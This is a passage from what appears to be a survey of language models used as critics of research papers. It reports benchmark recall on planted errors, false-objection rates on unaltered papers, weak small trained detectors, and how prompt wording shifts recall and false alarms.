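|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
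| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 19.8 |

On ProcessBench, where a critic gets one guess, o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors in the hardest problems. GPT-5 had ten guesses on these papers and found the altered passage in well under half of them. The comparison is loose, because a paper has far more passages than a solution has steps, and its argument depends on experiments, equations and citations together. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because they helped write the errors they were tested on, although Gemini still came last.

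### Errors that need another paper

Zubeldia and colleagues tested the problem of outside evidence directly. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made three altered copies of each. Each copy had four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one "general issue", which could be anything from a typing mistake to a contradiction between the abstract and the body. One astrophysics paper had too few equations, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

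The next table gives recall for three systems that received the same detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 read the paper in one call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, which the same researchers built, combines several models and must retrieve the cited papers before it judges claims about them. Each cell gives recall for astrophysics, then for machine learning.

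| Planted error | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Code (%) | Skepthical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.6 / 91.1 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 |
| Numbers | 79.5 / 91.1 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 80.0 / 91.1 |
| General issues | 72.7 / 84.4 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| Citations | 18.2 / 57.8 | 26.7 / 60.0 | 46.7 / 53.3 |

Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to detect. In one, a probability quoted from an earlier paper changed from 14.3% to 16.5%, which a reader can't notice without having the earlier paper or remembering it. Skepthical found far more of these errors than the other systems did. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers, but according to its logs, it never did.

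The difference mostly disappeared in machine learning, whose literature the models appear to know better. Zubeldia and colleagues also judged that a reader with general knowledge of the field could catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. A critic that reasons well but knows little about a field will therefore miss some errors unless it is required to look up the sources.

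Zubeldia and colleagues measured much higher recall on mathematical errors than Nguyen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 caught less than half of the small changes to equations. But a third of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted were blatant, such as an equation whose units can't match. Recall depends heavily on who planted the errors and how, so figures from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

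More serious errors weren't always easier to find. Averaged over the stronger systems, recall on general issues in the machine-learning papers was 71.1% for typos and similar slips, and 45.2% for more serious problems such as methods that don't match the results. The slips are visible in one line, while finding the serious problems requires comparing distant parts of the paper.

A panel of language models decided which errors each review had found. One of the researchers repeated 132 of these decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel gave credit that the researcher would not have.

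### Detectors trained on papers

Training on mathematics might matter less if developers could train critics directly on papers. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small open models of this kind. One, the detector from *PaperAudit-Bench*, a benchmark of errors in research papers, is built on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. The other, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences.

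The PaperAudit-Bench detector found 2.3% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. OpenReviewer-8B found 1.1% and 1.7%. Both missed almost all the errors even in machine learning, the field they were trained for, and they had the two highest shares of false objections in the study.

These results show that familiarity with the form of a paper or review is not enough to find errors, but they don't show that training on papers fails in general. Both models are much smaller than the frontier models, and OpenReviewer-8B saw only the first 15 pages of each paper. Reviews also say what a reviewer disliked, often without locating an error, so learning to write them is not the same as learning to find mistakes.

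### Objections to unaltered papers

Recall says nothing about false objections, which Zubeldia and colleagues measured on an unaltered copy of each paper. GPT-4.1 extracted the definite objections from each review and sorted them into the same four types. Zubeldia and colleagues then checked each type in a different way:

- For citations, two language models read the cited papers, and a third settled disagreements.
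- For numbers, a model turned the objection into a calculation, and a program ran it.
- For mathematics, Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the claim with computer algebra and an analysis of units.
- For general issues, three language models read the whole paper and voted.

The check then classified each objection as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The headline rate is the share of a system's objections classified as false, whereas correct accuracy is a share of sound pieces of work.

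Most systems did well by this measure. Every system except the two small open models had a rate below 9% in astrophysics, and six of nine had a rate below 10% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Pooled over the frontier systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections in both fields.

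Objections to mathematics and objections to empirical claims were checked differently, so it isn't safe to conclude that critics are bad at judging the first and good at judging the second in papers. Computer algebra can refute an objection to an equation, but very little can refute an objection that a paper overstates its findings or explains a method too briefly, so a panel of language models will seldom call it clearly false. The 3% may mostly reflect the vagueness of the objections. The panel's three judges also often disagreed with one another, and no person checked any of the verdicts on false objections.

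The module that checks mathematics first has to turn a paper's equation into code, and a mistake in that translation could make a valid objection look false, just as mistranslations into Lean produced wrong labels in LeanPRM. When Skepthical reviewed the altered astrophysics papers, the section this module wrote identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors found in the full reviews. The module was also judging objections from its own system, which might have made Skepthical's results look better than they should.

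The high rates for mathematics still fit earlier evidence. Sun's critic rejected valid proofs because they left standard assumptions unstated, and papers in applied fields leave out more than proofs do. The machine learning figure may rest on few objections, because those papers have a median of five displayed equations, compared with twelve in astrophysics.

Neither figure measures whether training on mathematics carries over to criticizing papers. The critics were general models, and the experiment compared types of objection, not critics with and without that training. A critic trained to find wrong steps could plausibly raise fewer false objections to equations, or it could keep demanding justification that papers don't normally give.

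### How many objections a sound paper attracts

The share of objections found to be wrong depends greatly on how they are judged. In SPOT, 94% of o3's objections failed to match a known error. In the clean-copy test, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. The two tests used different models and prompts, but they also treated doubtful objections differently. Son and colleagues counted every objection that matched no known error as false, while Zubeldia and colleagues counted only those that a check rejected. The share of objections worth an author's time probably lies between these extremes.

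The yes-or-no verdict of the mathematical test can't carry over to research papers. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and compared well-received papers with poorly received ones, as measured by citations, awards and review scores. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made an average of 22.2 comments on the poorly received papers and 15.8 on the well-received ones. A critic that passed a paper only when it had no objections would pass hardly any of the good ones.

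The number of comments still helps distinguish the two groups. Given a random paper from each group, GPT-5.5 made more comments on the poorly received one 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Grok-4.1-Fast did so 80% of the time with far fewer comments, 6.8 against 2.2. This suggests that a user could judge a paper by comparing its number of objections with the usual number for its field, although the count doesn't show whether any particular objection is right.

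User reactions to a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that its main weakness is over-flagging. The site showed 27,587 comments and received 407 votes in favour and 283 against. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons for the votes against and checked a sample by hand.

| Likely reason for a vote against | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged something that wasn't a problem | 38.5 |
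| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3 |
| The comment was valid but trivial | 17.3 |
| The comment asked for unreasonable detail | 15.2 |
| The system had misread the file | 6.4 |

Only 2.5% of the comments got a vote, so these figures don't give a rate of false objections. They do suggest that a critic of papers can annoy its users both with comments about things that aren't problems and with comments that are valid but trivial. The first kind is a false alarm by any standard, but a strict first-error test in mathematics would count the second as a correct flag.

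### Prompts that ask for errors

The instructions given to a critic affect both its recall and its false objections, as they did for solutions and proofs. Zubeldia and colleagues compared three prompts on the same papers. The first only asked for a referee report. The second, of 471 words, listed the four kinds of error to look for, with short examples. The third, of 5,946 words, also explained in detail how to look for them. For astrophysics, the table gives the share of planted errors found, then the share of objections to unaltered papers that were judged false.

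| Model | Asked for a report (%) | Given a list of error types (%) | Given detailed instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 19.3 | 53.3 / 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 8.7 | 68.9 / 17.1 | 61.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 7.0 | 20.9 / 27.3 | 37.3 / 5.6 |

When asked only for a report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about one in forty of the planted mathematical errors. A model that finds over half of the admitted errors in SPOT's mathematics papers can therefore miss nearly all errors if nobody tells it to look for them. Part of the difference must come from the prompt, although the papers and errors also differ.

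All three models found more errors when told which kinds to look for, but the share of false objections rose to between 17% and 27%. Most of the extra false objections were about mathematics. The detailed instructions brought the rate down to 6% or less, and only GPT-5.5 lost much recall. Sun saw a similar pattern with proofs, where instructions on how to check each step worked better than telling the model to be strict.

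The detailed instructions did not have this benefit in machine learning. GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors with them and 76.1% with the shorter list, and its share of false objections fell from 21.4% to 13.0%. That share stayed at about 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models had lower rates when asked only for a report.

Some of these changes come from how the share is calculated. When simply asked for a report, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the unaltered machine-learning papers, 12 of them false. With detailed instructions, it raised 69, 9 of them false. The false share rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the detailed instructions removed many general comments, which the judges hardly ever called false. A developer who looked only at the share would think the critic had got worse, even though an author would have fewer false objections to answer.
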